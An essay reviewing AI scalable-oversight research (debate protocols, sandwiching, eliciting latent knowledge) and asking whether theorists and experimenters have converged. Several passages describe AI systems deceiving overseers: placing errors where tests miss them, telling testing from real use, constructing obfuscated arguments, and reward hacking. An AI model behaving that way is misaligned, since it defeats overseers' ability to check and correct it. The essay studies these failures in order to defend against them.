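# Have theoretical and experimental research on AI oversight converged since 2023?

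## Two standards for judging AI oversight

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that deals with supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. The difficulty comes from how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for chatbots, people score or compare a model's answers, and training shifts the model towards answers that score well. High scores mostly go to good work when people can check it, but when they can't, training favours work that looks right to them and may be wrong.

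The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of asking an AI for a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment. A supervisor who doesn't follow the science cannot tell whether the report is correct, and so cannot reliably reward better reports. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares this to a chess novice, who will rarely spot a grandmaster's bad moves. The supervisor still has to reward or reject the AI's reports, because training depends on that feedback.

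Two groups of researchers study AI oversight. One, largely from theoretical computer science, looks for methods it can defend by argument or proof. The other, mostly in AI companies and universities, tests methods on real language models. The groups use many of the same terms, and debate is the oldest idea they share.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Both systems see a question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. If the question is where to go on vacation, one system might say Alaska and the other Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow a single line of argument to a point a human can settle, rather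 than survey everything about both places. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question. The claim could fail, for instance, if a dishonest debater can produce an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument containing an error that the honest debater cannot feasibly find.

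Sandwiching is a way of testing such methods before superhuman systems exist. Researchers pick a task on which a model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model, and the experts help only at the end, by marking the result. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version of this test, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021, using existing answer keys in place of experts. Participants answered hard exam questions, or questions about a story they had no time to read, while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The study was small, with five people and 100 questions per task. Because the design needs people who lack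 the skill being tested, the researchers dropped one person from each group for doing too well unaided (84% on the exam questions, against 57% for the others), which left four people per task.

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, says the model should honestly answer "straightforward" questions, whose answers are unambiguous and known to the model. The standard illustration, from Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), *Eliciting latent knowledge*, is a vault with a diamond in it. An AI runs the vault's machinery and predicts what the camera will show. Some plans swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage still looks fine. The predicting model must in some sense represent the tampering,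 since it predicts the doctored footage correctly. So one might train a "reporter" on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly on hard ones. This hope is related to weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels becomes more accurate than those labels. But two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One translates what the model knows into human terms. The other works out what a person watching the footage would believe, so it answers wrongly exactly when the tampering is good enough to fool people.

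### Rejecting a method on paper

ARC uses a worst-case standard, accepting an oversight method only if no plausible model, including an adversarial one, would defeat it. ARC says on its website that it is "unsatisfied with an algorithm if we can see any plausible story" of how the algorithm eventually breaks down.

Christiano and colleagues describe the work as a game between a "builder", who proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker", who describes a situation in which it might fail and a bad model that it could produce there. The builder may argue that the situation makes no sense, but not that it is unlikely. In the vault example, the breaker supposes that the AI reasons with a single large Bayes net, a web of variables joined by probabilities. Christiano and colleagues grant that no real network will be that tidy, but they think the supposition is fair because it is neither contradictory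 nor physically impossible. They also doubt that a method that fails when the AI's reasoning is simple would work when it is messier.

The breaker's stories do have to be plausible, though. In *My research methodology*, Christiano's longest defence of the approach, one story concerns an AI that predicts the world by simulating it at the level of atoms. This story fails because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains that same computer. Christiano then revises it so that the AI could reason at a high level about some things and still use concepts alien to people. The revised story is plausible, so it again counts against the training method. How much weight the standard carries therefore depends on what counts as "plausible", and Christiano acknowledges that he uses the word very broadly.

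The best reason for being this strict is that oversight could fail with too little warning. A method that relies on people catching an AI's tricks may work well up to human level and stop working soon after. Christiano and colleagues fear that this failure would be hard to study beforehand and would leave too little time to invent a replacement. The essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* explains a practical reason by comparison with cryptography. Cryptographers assume that someone is always listening, though they don't believe this of every message, because the assumption is simple and a scheme that is secure under it is also secure under milder conditions.

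ARC admits that its standard may cause it to miss methods that work because of some helpful structure in real neural networks. To meet the standard, Christiano expects convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a hole in them, not a proof of safety. He guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding any method that would get that far.

### Accepting what works and repairing it

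The AI companies use a standard closer to empirical adequacy. They accept a method because it performs well enough in tests on existing models, and they change it as failures turn up. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes safety as a science that proceeds by "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". Iterative deployment means releasing a series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, and using what goes wrong with each to make the next safer.

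Anthropic probably gives the best argument for working this way. The space of possible AI systems and failures is too large to explore "from the armchair alone", so a researcher without experiments will focus on problems that never arise and overlook large ones that do. Some methods also can't be studied on weak models. Anthropic's example is debate, because a model has to argue reasonably well before researchers can test whether its arguments help a judge.

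The two standards reflect a disagreement about how AI will develop. OpenAI used to think of artificial general intelligence as a sudden jump and now sees a continuous series of systems. If that's right, dealing with today's failures helps developers prepare for later ones. That preparation may not help if the important failures begin only once a model can outwit its supervisors. OpenAI acknowledges this uncertainty, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and Anthropic notes that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Both companies disagree with ARC about what to do in the meantime.

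### What a 99% success rate leaves open

If an oversight method produces a model that is right 99% of the time, and people use that model a million times, it will make about 10,000 errors.

If the errors fall at random, this may be tolerable. If a mistake would do serious damage in 1,000 of the million uses, random errors would affect about ten of those. Asking the model each question three times and taking the majority answer would also cut the total from 10,000 errors to about 300, if the errors are independent and each question has only two possible answers.

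A model that chooses where to err can fail on all 1,000 of the dangerous uses, make 9,000 other errors, and still be 99% accurate. Asking it three times doesn't help, because it gives the same wrong answer each time. Ordinary testing also offers little protection. A model that errs on only 100 chosen uses in the million is 99.99% accurate, and a tester who draws 1,000 uses at random has about a 90% chance of seeing no errors. A model that can tell a test from real use could be even harder to catch.

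The same worry applies to the theorists' own work. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, hopes for asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process will meet a specification given enough data, training and model capacity. The team points out in its 2025 research agenda that such proofs usually leave a small rate of failure. Learning theory treats those failures as scattered at random over the data, but the worst case for safety is a model that controls where they occur. A theorem with a 1% error term would therefore not satisfy ARC's standard by itself, because someone would still have to show that the model can't choose which cases make up that 1%.

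Experimenters can fairly reply that this is hypothetical until someone catches a model choosing where to make errors, but ARC would rather not wait for that evidence.

### How the groups drew apart

In 2018 the division between theory and experiment hardly existed. Irving, Christiano and Amodei all worked at OpenAI, and their debate paper contained both a theorem and an experiment. In the experiment, two agents competed to convince a simple image classifier which digit it was looking at, and the debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw only six pixels. They wanted debate in ordinary language, but the language models of the time weren't good enough. Most experiments had to wait for better models, while theoretical work could continue.

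By the end of 2021, Christiano was at ARC, ruling out algorithms on paper, and Amodei was at Anthropic, which held that serious safety research needs the largest models and a company able to work with them. So theoretical and experimental work had separate employers and very different budgets. In late 2022, Bowman and colleagues still described experimental work on debate and related methods as relatively scarce.

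Each side also showed some disdain for the other. In a 2022 online exchange among safety researchers, one participant argued that the vast majority of the technical work still needed was empirical, and was "quite skeptical" of most theoretical alignment research. The participant made an exception for ARC's research, while disclosing a close personal tie to ARC. Another replied that five years of supposedly empirical alignment research had made models more capable and solved approximately none of the alignment problem. Christiano took a milder position than either. In *My research methodology*, he recommends pursuing theory and applied work in parallel, puts the chance that no big theoretical insight is coming at perhaps 50%, and expects applied work to eventually outweigh theory by orders of magnitude, even if the theory succeeds.

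### The claim that they have met

Nobody seems to have made the full case that theoretical and experimental research have converged, but parts of it are easy to find. UK AISI's agenda combines theoretical arguments that a method works, experimental data to validate the theory, and engineering to make the method efficient, with each informing the others. Its list of open experiments comes directly from the mathematics of debate and includes testing whether obfuscated arguments occur when AI systems debate. OpenAI's chief scientist now also describes the problem in terms a theorist would recognise. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that a main current method of alignment training can be very effective in the average case but brittle, and that the field has no satisfactory theory of how models generalize to situations unlike their training.

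One complaint against this picture is that the theorists' experiments are still tiny. ARC now runs code and holds contests, but one of the results it rates most highly is an algorithm for estimating the average output of a multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network. ARC's public contest with the company AIcrowd also concerns perceptrons, ones with random weights. These networks are far simpler than a language model. The theorists would answer, as Christiano did about toy cases generally, that a method has to work on simple systems before anyone should trust it on complicated ones. That is a good reason to start small, but it doesn't tell an experimenter when the results will be relevant to the models companies actually train.

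The other complaint is that the laboratories voice worst-case worries but still apply average-case standards. Among named critics, Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, comes closest to making this complaint. Fortune (2025) reported that he read OpenAI's statement on safety and alignment as favouring the release of models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He was criticising the burden of proof for releasing a model, which is a broader issue than oversight, but the two standards also differ on the burden of proof. ARC considers a method unsafe until it can no longer find a plausible way for the method to fail, while on Brundage's reading OpenAI would consider a model safe until someone shows the harm.

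Pachocki's essay is harder to classify. It argues that confidence in safety has to limit how fast companies scale their systems, and that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. But Pachocki doubts that a theory of generalization will arrive soon, so that confidence would have to come mainly from testing and monitoring the models themselves. This is still a standard of empirical adequacy, though a stricter one.

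## What would count as real convergence

Suppose a team at an AI company publishes a paper about using one language model to check another's answers. The introduction warns that a dishonest model could choose where to make its errors, and cites ARC on the problem. The team then tests the checker on 1,000 questions and reports that it gave the right verdict on 94% of them. Theory and experiment would appear to have converged in the paper's introduction, but not in its results.

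Two groups of researchers can share a problem statement, methods, results that each relies on, and a standard for accepting a solution. The invented team shares a problem statement with ARC. This is weak evidence of convergence, since the team could delete the paragraph that states the problem and run exactly the same experiment. Many citations also have little effect on the research in the papers that include them. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020), in *Status drives how we cite*, asked 9,380 authors from many fields how much certain references had influenced their papers, and they said that 54% of the references had minor or very minor influence. The lowest option on the five-point scale was that the paper would have been very similar without the reference. In language-processing research, which is closer to AI oversight, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*,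 found that 60% of citations in papers from three 2025 conferences only mention earlier work as background.

Sharing methods takes more effort, because experimenters have to learn some mathematics or theorists have to learn to train large models. Even reading the other side's work can be hard. *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists* reports that papers in ecology and evolution receive 28% fewer citations for each additional equation per page. Relying on the other side's results also adds risk, because a mistake in a theorem then becomes a mistake in the experimenter's safety claim.

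A common standard would require the largest concessions, because each group would have to change how it judges methods. A company that adopted ARC's worst-case standard would have to reject some methods with excellent test scores. If ARC adopted empirical adequacy as its standard, it would have to stop rejecting methods on theoretical grounds alone.

Convergence is substantive if each side's results or standards change what the other side does. It is rhetorical if the two sides share vocabulary and citations but do not change their methods, priorities or standards.

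### Five tests

Shared benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, are the easiest thing to check. If convergence is substantive, theorists and experimenters should report results on the same tasks, including the cases that worry the theorists, such as obfuscated arguments. If it is rhetorical, each group will mention the other's problem but keep scoring its methods on its own tasks. Several years of shared vocabulary without a shared task would be evidence against substantive convergence, and a theory group dropping a method after it scored poorly on the experimenters' benchmark would be evidence for it. The two groups also need to look at the same number. If experimenters read the average score and theorists read the worst one, they have little in common beyond the dataset. The invented paper fails this test because the team never included a model that was trying to place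 its errors where the checker would miss them.

Joint authorship is also easy to count, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The 2018 debate paper had both a theorem and an experiment, and the groups still drew apart. If convergence is substantive, people from both sides should write more joint papers in which the theorem and the experiment depend on each other. Adding a theorist to the invented paper's author list, for example, would matter only if the theorist also changed the experiment. If convergence is only rhetorical, joint papers should be rare, or their theorems should accompany experiments that would have been run anyway. A good number of papers whose two halves depend on each other would count against rhetoric, but if the same five people wrote all of them, that would count against any claim about the groups as a whole.

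Changing priorities means giving something up. An experimental group that takes theory seriously should at some point drop a planned study, or move staff and computing power to a question that a theorist raised. Theorists should likewise stop working on problems that experiments show to be unimportant. If the convergence is only rhetorical, groups will add to their research agendas without changing their budgets. Dropped projects or reassigned resources that a group attributes to the other side's results would therefore be evidence of real convergence, and years of unchanged staffing and computing would be evidence against it.

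Teplitskiy and colleagues found that references authors discovered before starting a project scored about a point higher for influence than those they discovered while finishing the manuscript. If the hypothetical team had read ARC before designing its experiment, the design would probably show some trace of it. It shows none, so a reader could reasonably guess that the team added the citation during the write-up.

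The groups can also use each other's results, and this is probably the most informative test of convergence. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025), a talk from Pfau's time at UK AISI, explains how this might work for debate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In Pfau's sketch, theorists prove that the debaters are honest at every equilibrium of the game, roughly a situation in which neither debater could do better by changing strategy. Experimenters then gather evidence that training has reached an equilibrium. Both results are needed, because the proof doesn't cover a model that is still short of equilibrium, and reaching equilibrium doesn't ensure honesty if some equilibria are dishonest.

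Sometimes the experiment comes before the theory. Irving told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2026 that researchers first ran into obfuscated arguments in debates between people, and that a theoretical model of the problem was then easy to write down. If convergence is substantive, experimenters should measure the same quantity that a theorem assumes, and theorists should revise the theorem when measurements contradict its assumption. It would be evidence of merely rhetorical convergence if experimenters described a study as inspired by a theorem but measured something else, or if theorists kept an assumption that experiments had refuted.

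Biologists largely agree that theory and empirical work should inform each other, but they have found this hard in practice. Nakagawa, Armitage and colleagues, in *Poor hypotheses and research waste in biology*, report that 91% of theorists and 80% of empirical researchers agree on the importance of a tight feedback loop between their work. But when Servedio (2019), in *An effective mutualism*, asked theorists in ecology and evolution how non-theoretical papers had cited their models, they judged only 45% of the citations to be both correct and specific, while 36% were general references to the topic and 19% were wrong. Nakagawa and colleagues also describe a theory of how competing species coexist that makes few quantitative predictions, so researchers who use it can call their work theoretically motivated without testing the theory.

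Citing a theorem isn't enough to pass, so the invented team's 94% fails as it stands. It could have passed if a debate theorem assumed a judge who is right at least 90% of the time on simple questions, and the 1,000 questions were of that kind, because that average would then be the number a theorist needed.

A common acceptance standard is the hardest test to pass because theorists and experimenters would have to accept or reject a method on the same evidence. If the convergence is only rhetorical, each group will praise the other's concerns and go on deciding as before. A company that held back a well-tested method solely because of an unanswered argument about a plausible failure would be strong evidence of real convergence. If the company acknowledged the argument but used the method anyway because of its average scores, that would be evidence against it.

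The invented team does the latter on a small scale. Even a perfect score wouldn't satisfy ARC, because 1,000 random questions could easily miss a small number of deliberately chosen errors. However, failing this test may not reveal much about theory and experiment in particular. Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI argued at a March 2026 workshop, described in *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, that the field has no shared definition of what makes an AI system safe. If he's right, two groups of experimenters might fail the test too.

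The groups could pass most of these tests without merging. In *Trading Zone*, the historian of physics Peter Galison describes theorists and experimenters who have separate journals and conferences and often disagree about what exists and how to demonstrate it. He argues that they still work together, much as two cultures can trade goods while attaching quite different meanings to them. If AI oversight is similar, separate methods and a shortage of joint papers are weak evidence against convergence, and it matters more whether one group used the other's results. Then the most important tests are whether priorities changed and whether results passed in both directions.

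### Other explanations for the same evidence

Theoretical and experimental researchers may sound alike because they apply to the same funders. Pfau said that UK AISI wanted to fund theory, datasets and evaluations, all to fill gaps in safety cases. Researchers who apply for that money have a reason to describe their work in the funder's terms, even if they haven't read each other's work. Work that began before the funding, or without it, is better evidence of convergence.

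The field is also small, and researchers move between its organisations. Irving has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and UK AISI, and in 2026 he co-founded Resolution, a non-profit that combines theory with experiments. Its founding team came from UK AISI and the research group Timaeus. Researchers like Irving bring their way of describing the problem to each new employer, so two organisations may seem to have reached the same view independently when one person shaped both. A practice is more convincing evidence of convergence if it outlasts the person who brought it, or spreads to people who never worked with that person.

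Citation by habit may become a bigger problem as researchers write with AI. Liu and colleagues removed citation sentences from conference papers and had six language models fill the gaps. In the human versions, 19% of citations contrasted the cited work with the paper's own or disagreed with it, compared with 11–17% in the models' versions. The models wrote supportive sentences in place of 12.5–31% of the critical human ones. If researchers draft papers this way, the literature could appear to agree more without anyone having changed their mind. Citations can also understate convergence, since a company may use a theorist's idea without publishing that it did.

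The hardest explanation of apparent convergence to rule out is that both sides are reacting to the same new models. Irving cites reward hacking, in which a model raises its training reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better, as a reason to worry about stronger systems. Christiano, who returned to run ARC in 2026, makes a similar point in *Returning to ARC* with the example of a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to get reward. Experimenters have seen similar behaviour. If they now test for models that exploit their judges, they may be responding to a theorist's warning or only to what they saw. Theorists deserve credit if the experimenters started testing before the behaviour appeared, or adopted some detail of the theorists' account that the behaviour alone wouldn't have suggested.

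### Agreeing on the problem and dividing the work

The two sides might also agree on the problem and deliberately do different work. Christiano describes ARC's research roughly this way. In *Returning to ARC*, he guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he calls ARC's approach "the most promising single backup plan" for that case. He thinks it makes sense for many people to work on the existing methods. Resolution likewise says that people inside AI companies, who have close access to the strongest models, are best placed to tackle some problems and outsiders to tackle others. Irving says companies study the models nearest to superintelligence that they can train, while Resolution will add mathematical models of superintelligence and small experiments that reproduce a particular obstacle.

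A division of labour would look like rhetoric by most of the five tests, because it would produce separate methods, few joint papers and different standards for work in progress. Unlike rhetoric, it needs a handover. Someone must be able to name what one group will deliver and when the other would use it, and the receiving group must have made some preparation for using it. The form of what is delivered also matters. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told the March workshop that many theoretical proposals remain disconnected from how companies train and deploy models. He suggested that theory is most useful when it yields testable predictions and concrete solutions and takes account of computing costs.

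A handover is hard to check for when the work is a backup plan, because nobody uses the backup while the main plan seems to be working. ARC has at least said that it hopes to deliver a way to explain a network's behaviour mechanistically, predict from the explanation how the model will act in unfamiliar situations, and use those predictions in training. Christiano gives the work about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. If it is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6–12 months. That would help settle whether ARC has anything to hand over, but not whether a company would use it. A company could give better evidence on that point by stating in advance what kind of failure would make it stop relying on its current methods.

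Both sides also have to accept the division, and the theorists don't seem content with it. Christiano says the safety community undervalues work like ARC's. Resolution calls most company approaches "essentially reactive" and thinks safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical. It adds that no existing non-profit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier. For now, the division looks more like a proposal from theorists than something the companies have agreed to.

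The invented team could make its paper part of a division of labour with fairly little extra work. It could keep the 94% figure, but it would have to say that it had not tested the checker against errors that a model chooses, name the theoretical work that is supposed to deal with those errors, and report the checker's accuracy on the questions that this work assumes the checker can answer correctly.

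## Proofs about debate and what prompted them

Theorists have been proving results about debate since 2018, long enough to check whether experiments have changed what they prove. A debate theorem specifies the rules (the protocol), the two debaters' computing power and the judge's abilities, and shows how well an honest strategy does under those conditions.

### The 2018 theorem

To study how hard a question two AI debaters could settle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, this judge can handle only problems that a fast algorithm can solve. If one AI can show it a solution, it can also handle problems whose answers may be hard to find but are easy to check, such as whether any timetable satisfies a long list of constraints. Adding a second AI that objects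 to the first extends the range further, as does each extra round of objections.

Debate with polynomially many rounds can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question, however long the calculation takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can do this. Suppose Alice, the first debater, states how many primes there are below a billion and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob, the second debater, picks that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 30 rounds, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. The judge only does some addition and one test, but Alice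 can't win unless her original total was right.

This works because Bob always knows which half is wrong. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and didn't expect trainable systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

The idea of debate in "AI safety via debate" grew out of an attempt to understand amplification, a related proposal in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones and an AI answers those. No experiment prompted the theorem. The paper's experiment with images of digits fits the theory but is a weak test of it. With six pixels, the judge was 88.9% accurate when the dishonest agent had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4% accurate when the agent could change its story during the game. This is what we would expect if debate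 works by holding a liar to one line of argument. But the agents chose their moves by searching through thousands of possible continuations, without any training, so the experiment doesn't show whether training produces good debaters.

### A false step that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported on debates with people as the debaters and judges. The dishonest debaters found several ways to cheat, such as using an ambiguous term and choosing its meaning only after hearing the honest side's reply. The remedy was cross-examination. In the AI version, a debater can question a separate copy of the opponent that hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so a shifting definition shows up as a contradiction.

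Barnes and Christiano had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which a dishonest debater could often construct.

Suppose such an argument has 10,000 steps and one of them is false. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 0.2% chance of finding it, and would have to check 5,000 for an even chance. Debate is meant to save the judge this work by having the honest debater point to the false step. But the honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong without knowing which step is false. It can then say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument, so the judge can't use that complaint to tell long sound arguments from long flawed ones.

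A cleaner example is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that this number isn't prime, so both debaters know it has factors. Alice claims it is prime anyway. She divides the possible factors into intervals and says that each interval contains none. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob would have to factor the number to find out which, and RSA encryption relies on that being infeasible.

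This doesn't contradict the 2018 theorem, since a Bob with unlimited computing power would factor the number. Irving and colleagues had also wondered in 2018 whether a debater might hide a flaw that the other failed to point out. The debates between people showed that this happens, and that theorists most needed to drop the assumption of unlimited computing power.

### Writing out every step

About three years passed before theorists had a protocol for honest debaters with limited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024; preprint November 2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proved that if an AI can solve a problem in T steps, an honest debater can win in roughly T log T steps, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with T. They call the method doubly efficient because both the honest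 debater and the judge do a manageable amount of work.

Alice has to write out her whole argument in steps that a careful person could check. Bob reads it and names one step as false, and the judge checks only that step. In the 10,000-step example, each step is simple enough that Bob can find the error by checking them all.

Someone has to write down the whole argument, but as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an AI's own reasoning may be short while the version that a person could judge is too long for the AI to produce. If Alice instead breaks the argument into parts and expands only the part that Bob disputes, Bob must again choose a part without knowing which one is false, and obfuscated arguments return. The theorem avoids this problem by limiting debate to arguments that an AI can write out in full.

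Brown-Cohen and colleagues also made the judge more realistic. People disagree, so the paper treats a human judgment as the answer of a randomly chosen person. One of its examples is a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. When Alice excludes a study, she has to estimate the share of people who would call it flawed, such as three-quarters. If Bob objects, human raters consider that study and the judge compares their answers with her estimate.

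Small errors in these estimates can add up over a long task. The theorem therefore requires that a small change in the probabilities of individual judgments change the probability of the final answer by at most K times as much. An average over a population easily meets this condition, but a test of whether an odd number of people said yes does not, because one wrong answer reverses the result.

The number of human judgments is proportional to K squared. In complexity theory this counts as constant because it doesn't depend on the length of the task, but the constant can be enormous. Even with K equal to 1, the values printed in the paper imply about 20 million human samples to settle a single disputed step. A more careful proof could probably reduce this number a great deal. As it stands, the theorem shows how the number of judgments grows, but it can't be used to estimate how many a debate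 would need in practice.

The motive for this work was mostly theoretical: to remove the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. But the paper's strongest theorems use cross-examination, a remedy from the human debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked the main theorem about random judgments in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, mainly to learn Lean.

### Stability

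Prover-estimator debate is the clearest case of an experiment prompting a theorem. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues set out to deal with obfuscated arguments, and cited the human debates as evidence that such arguments arise naturally.

In this protocol, Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true, but doesn't have to find the false step. Alice then picks a part and says whether that probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with that part until they reach a question that a person can answer directly. Apart from a small opening reward, Alice scores only by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors.

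Suppose Alice has hidden one false part among ten, and neither she nor Bob can tell which it is. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Alice gains nothing by picking one, because Bob's probabilities are right on average. Bob can therefore defeat the argument without finding its flaw.

But Bob could do the same to a sound argument. If all ten parts are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, Bob can still give each part 90% and deny the conclusion, while being only ten percentage points off on each part. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in sub-answers do not change the final answer much. An argument is stable with factor ρ (rho) if, for every possible pattern of errors in which each sub-answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong.

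A conclusion might depend on 1,000 yes-or-no sub-answers, each wrong 0.1% of the time. If the conclusion is their average, these errors shift it by about 0.1 percentage points at most, averaged over many cases. If the conclusion instead requires every step in a chain of 1,000 to hold, it could always be wrong even though each step is right 99.9% of the time. This would happen if exactly one step were wrong every time, and a different one on each occasion. For this chain, ρ is 1,000.

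The theorem deals with yes-or-no conclusions, so the closest thing to an average is a majority vote, which is stable only when the margin is wide. If two-thirds of 1,000 studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which makes ρ about 4. If sub-answers are wrong 0.1% of the time, the conclusion could then be wrong at most 0.4% of the time. But if the studies split 501 to 499, a single error is enough to overturn the majority, and ρ rises to about 500.

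If Alice is honest, has a stable argument and can answer every part of it correctly, she can win against any Bob. If she is dishonest, some Bob with somewhat more computing power than hers can hold down her average score, whether or not her argument is stable. The protocol therefore errs towards rejecting claims, and may reject a correct mathematical proof because proofs tend to depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might supply machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and use debate for the rest.

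"Somewhat more computing power" can mean far more if Alice splits her claims into many parts at once. The theorem's limit on Bob's size includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of parts in each split. That factor is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten, so the theorem is informative only when Alice splits her claims into a few parts at a time.

The proof also doesn't provide a usable Bob. It shows that a good Bob exists and is not too large, but it constructs his probabilities by repeatedly correcting them against the true answers, which nobody has for the questions that matter. A usable Bob would still have to come from training.

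Another limitation is that the guarantee holds only on average over questions. If the debaters reach equilibrium, Alice answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly, but she might still control which ones she gets wrong. A 99% success rate on an ordinary test has the same limitation.

The theorem was also wrong as first published. The original definition of stability used the conditional probability of each part, which depends on how the other parts turn out. The corrected definition uses each part's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and they are listed as authors on the version dated July 2026.

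### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues returned to the practical question of how much human attention debate requires. They counted the bits of the question and transcript that a judge must look at. They proved that, for any problem debate can efficiently settle, this number grows only logarithmically with the question's length. They put it at around 20 for a question a million bits long.

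Alice writes down the result of every operation in a calculation, and Bob writes down the address of one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the address and checks that operation. Most of the bits the judge reads are the address, so larger calculations require slightly more bits. By the paper's formula, the judge reads about 23 bits for a million operations and about 43 for a trillion.

Each of the 20 bits is a 0 or 1 in a formal calculation, and reading one is much easier than making a human judgment, such as whether a study is well designed. The theorem also assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, an assumption the 2023 paper had removed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they don't know whether the bound holds for debaters with limited computing power, or whether debates between real language models would follow it.

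No experiment prompted this theorem either. It is also of interest outside AI, because proving a slightly higher lower bound on the number of bits would be a breakthrough on an old question about how many logic gates certain calculations need.

### Guarantees for every question

The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) has the strongest guarantee so far. It keeps the stability condition but changes what Bob does. Alice splits her claim into parts and commits to an answer for each. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or choose a part at random for further debate.

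Suppose a claim counts as true if a majority of studies support it, and Alice says that 600 of 900 studies support a drug. If the drug doesn't actually have majority support, she is wrong about at least 150 of the 600. Bob picks one of the 600 at random and has at least a one-in-four chance of finding one she is wrong about. If Alice says instead that 451 of the 900 support the drug, Bob objects that one error would overturn her claim, and he wins. In both cases, he needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the studies, but he doesn't need to know which ones she is wrong about.

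The chosen study may need further argument, so the debaters repeat the procedure through d levels. Bob's chance of exposing a false claim in one debate is at least 1 in ρ^d, or 1 in 1,024 if ρ is 4 and there are five levels. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so a single loss is enough to expose a false claim. About 4,700 debates would therefore be enough to catch Alice making a false claim with 99% probability. If each claim had 99 parts, checking every part at all five levels would take 9.5 billion checks.

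Li and colleagues improve on prover-estimator debate in two ways. Their guarantee holds for each question separately, so a dishonest Alice can't look for questions where lying benefits her. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the other debater does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy could depend in complicated ways on Alice's. Li and colleagues expect a dominant strategy to be much easier to reach by training, but they have not tested this.

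This is probably the closest a debate theorem has come to ARC's worst-case standard. It would not satisfy ARC, however, because it covers the worst case only for the question and the opponent's strategy. The guarantee fails if the human answer at the last level is wrong, or if training hasn't produced a Bob who follows the protocol.

The same paper contains a negative result that helps to explain what happened in 2020. It treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that a protocol can ask people questions but can't inspect how they decide. Under that condition, no protocol can do much better than this one. For a chain of 10,000 steps, anyone who wants to be right 99% of the time must consult human judgment at least 9,800 times. That total includes Bob's own predictions of what people would say, so the judge doesn't have to do all the work, but together they must go through almost the whole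 chain. Barnes and Christiano therefore couldn't have found rules of this kind that needed far fewer judgments for arguments that depend on every step.

The work seems to have grown out of the repair to the 2025 theorem. Its four authors include the three theorists who made the repair, and both papers use the equivalence between stability and a quantity already known in complexity theory.

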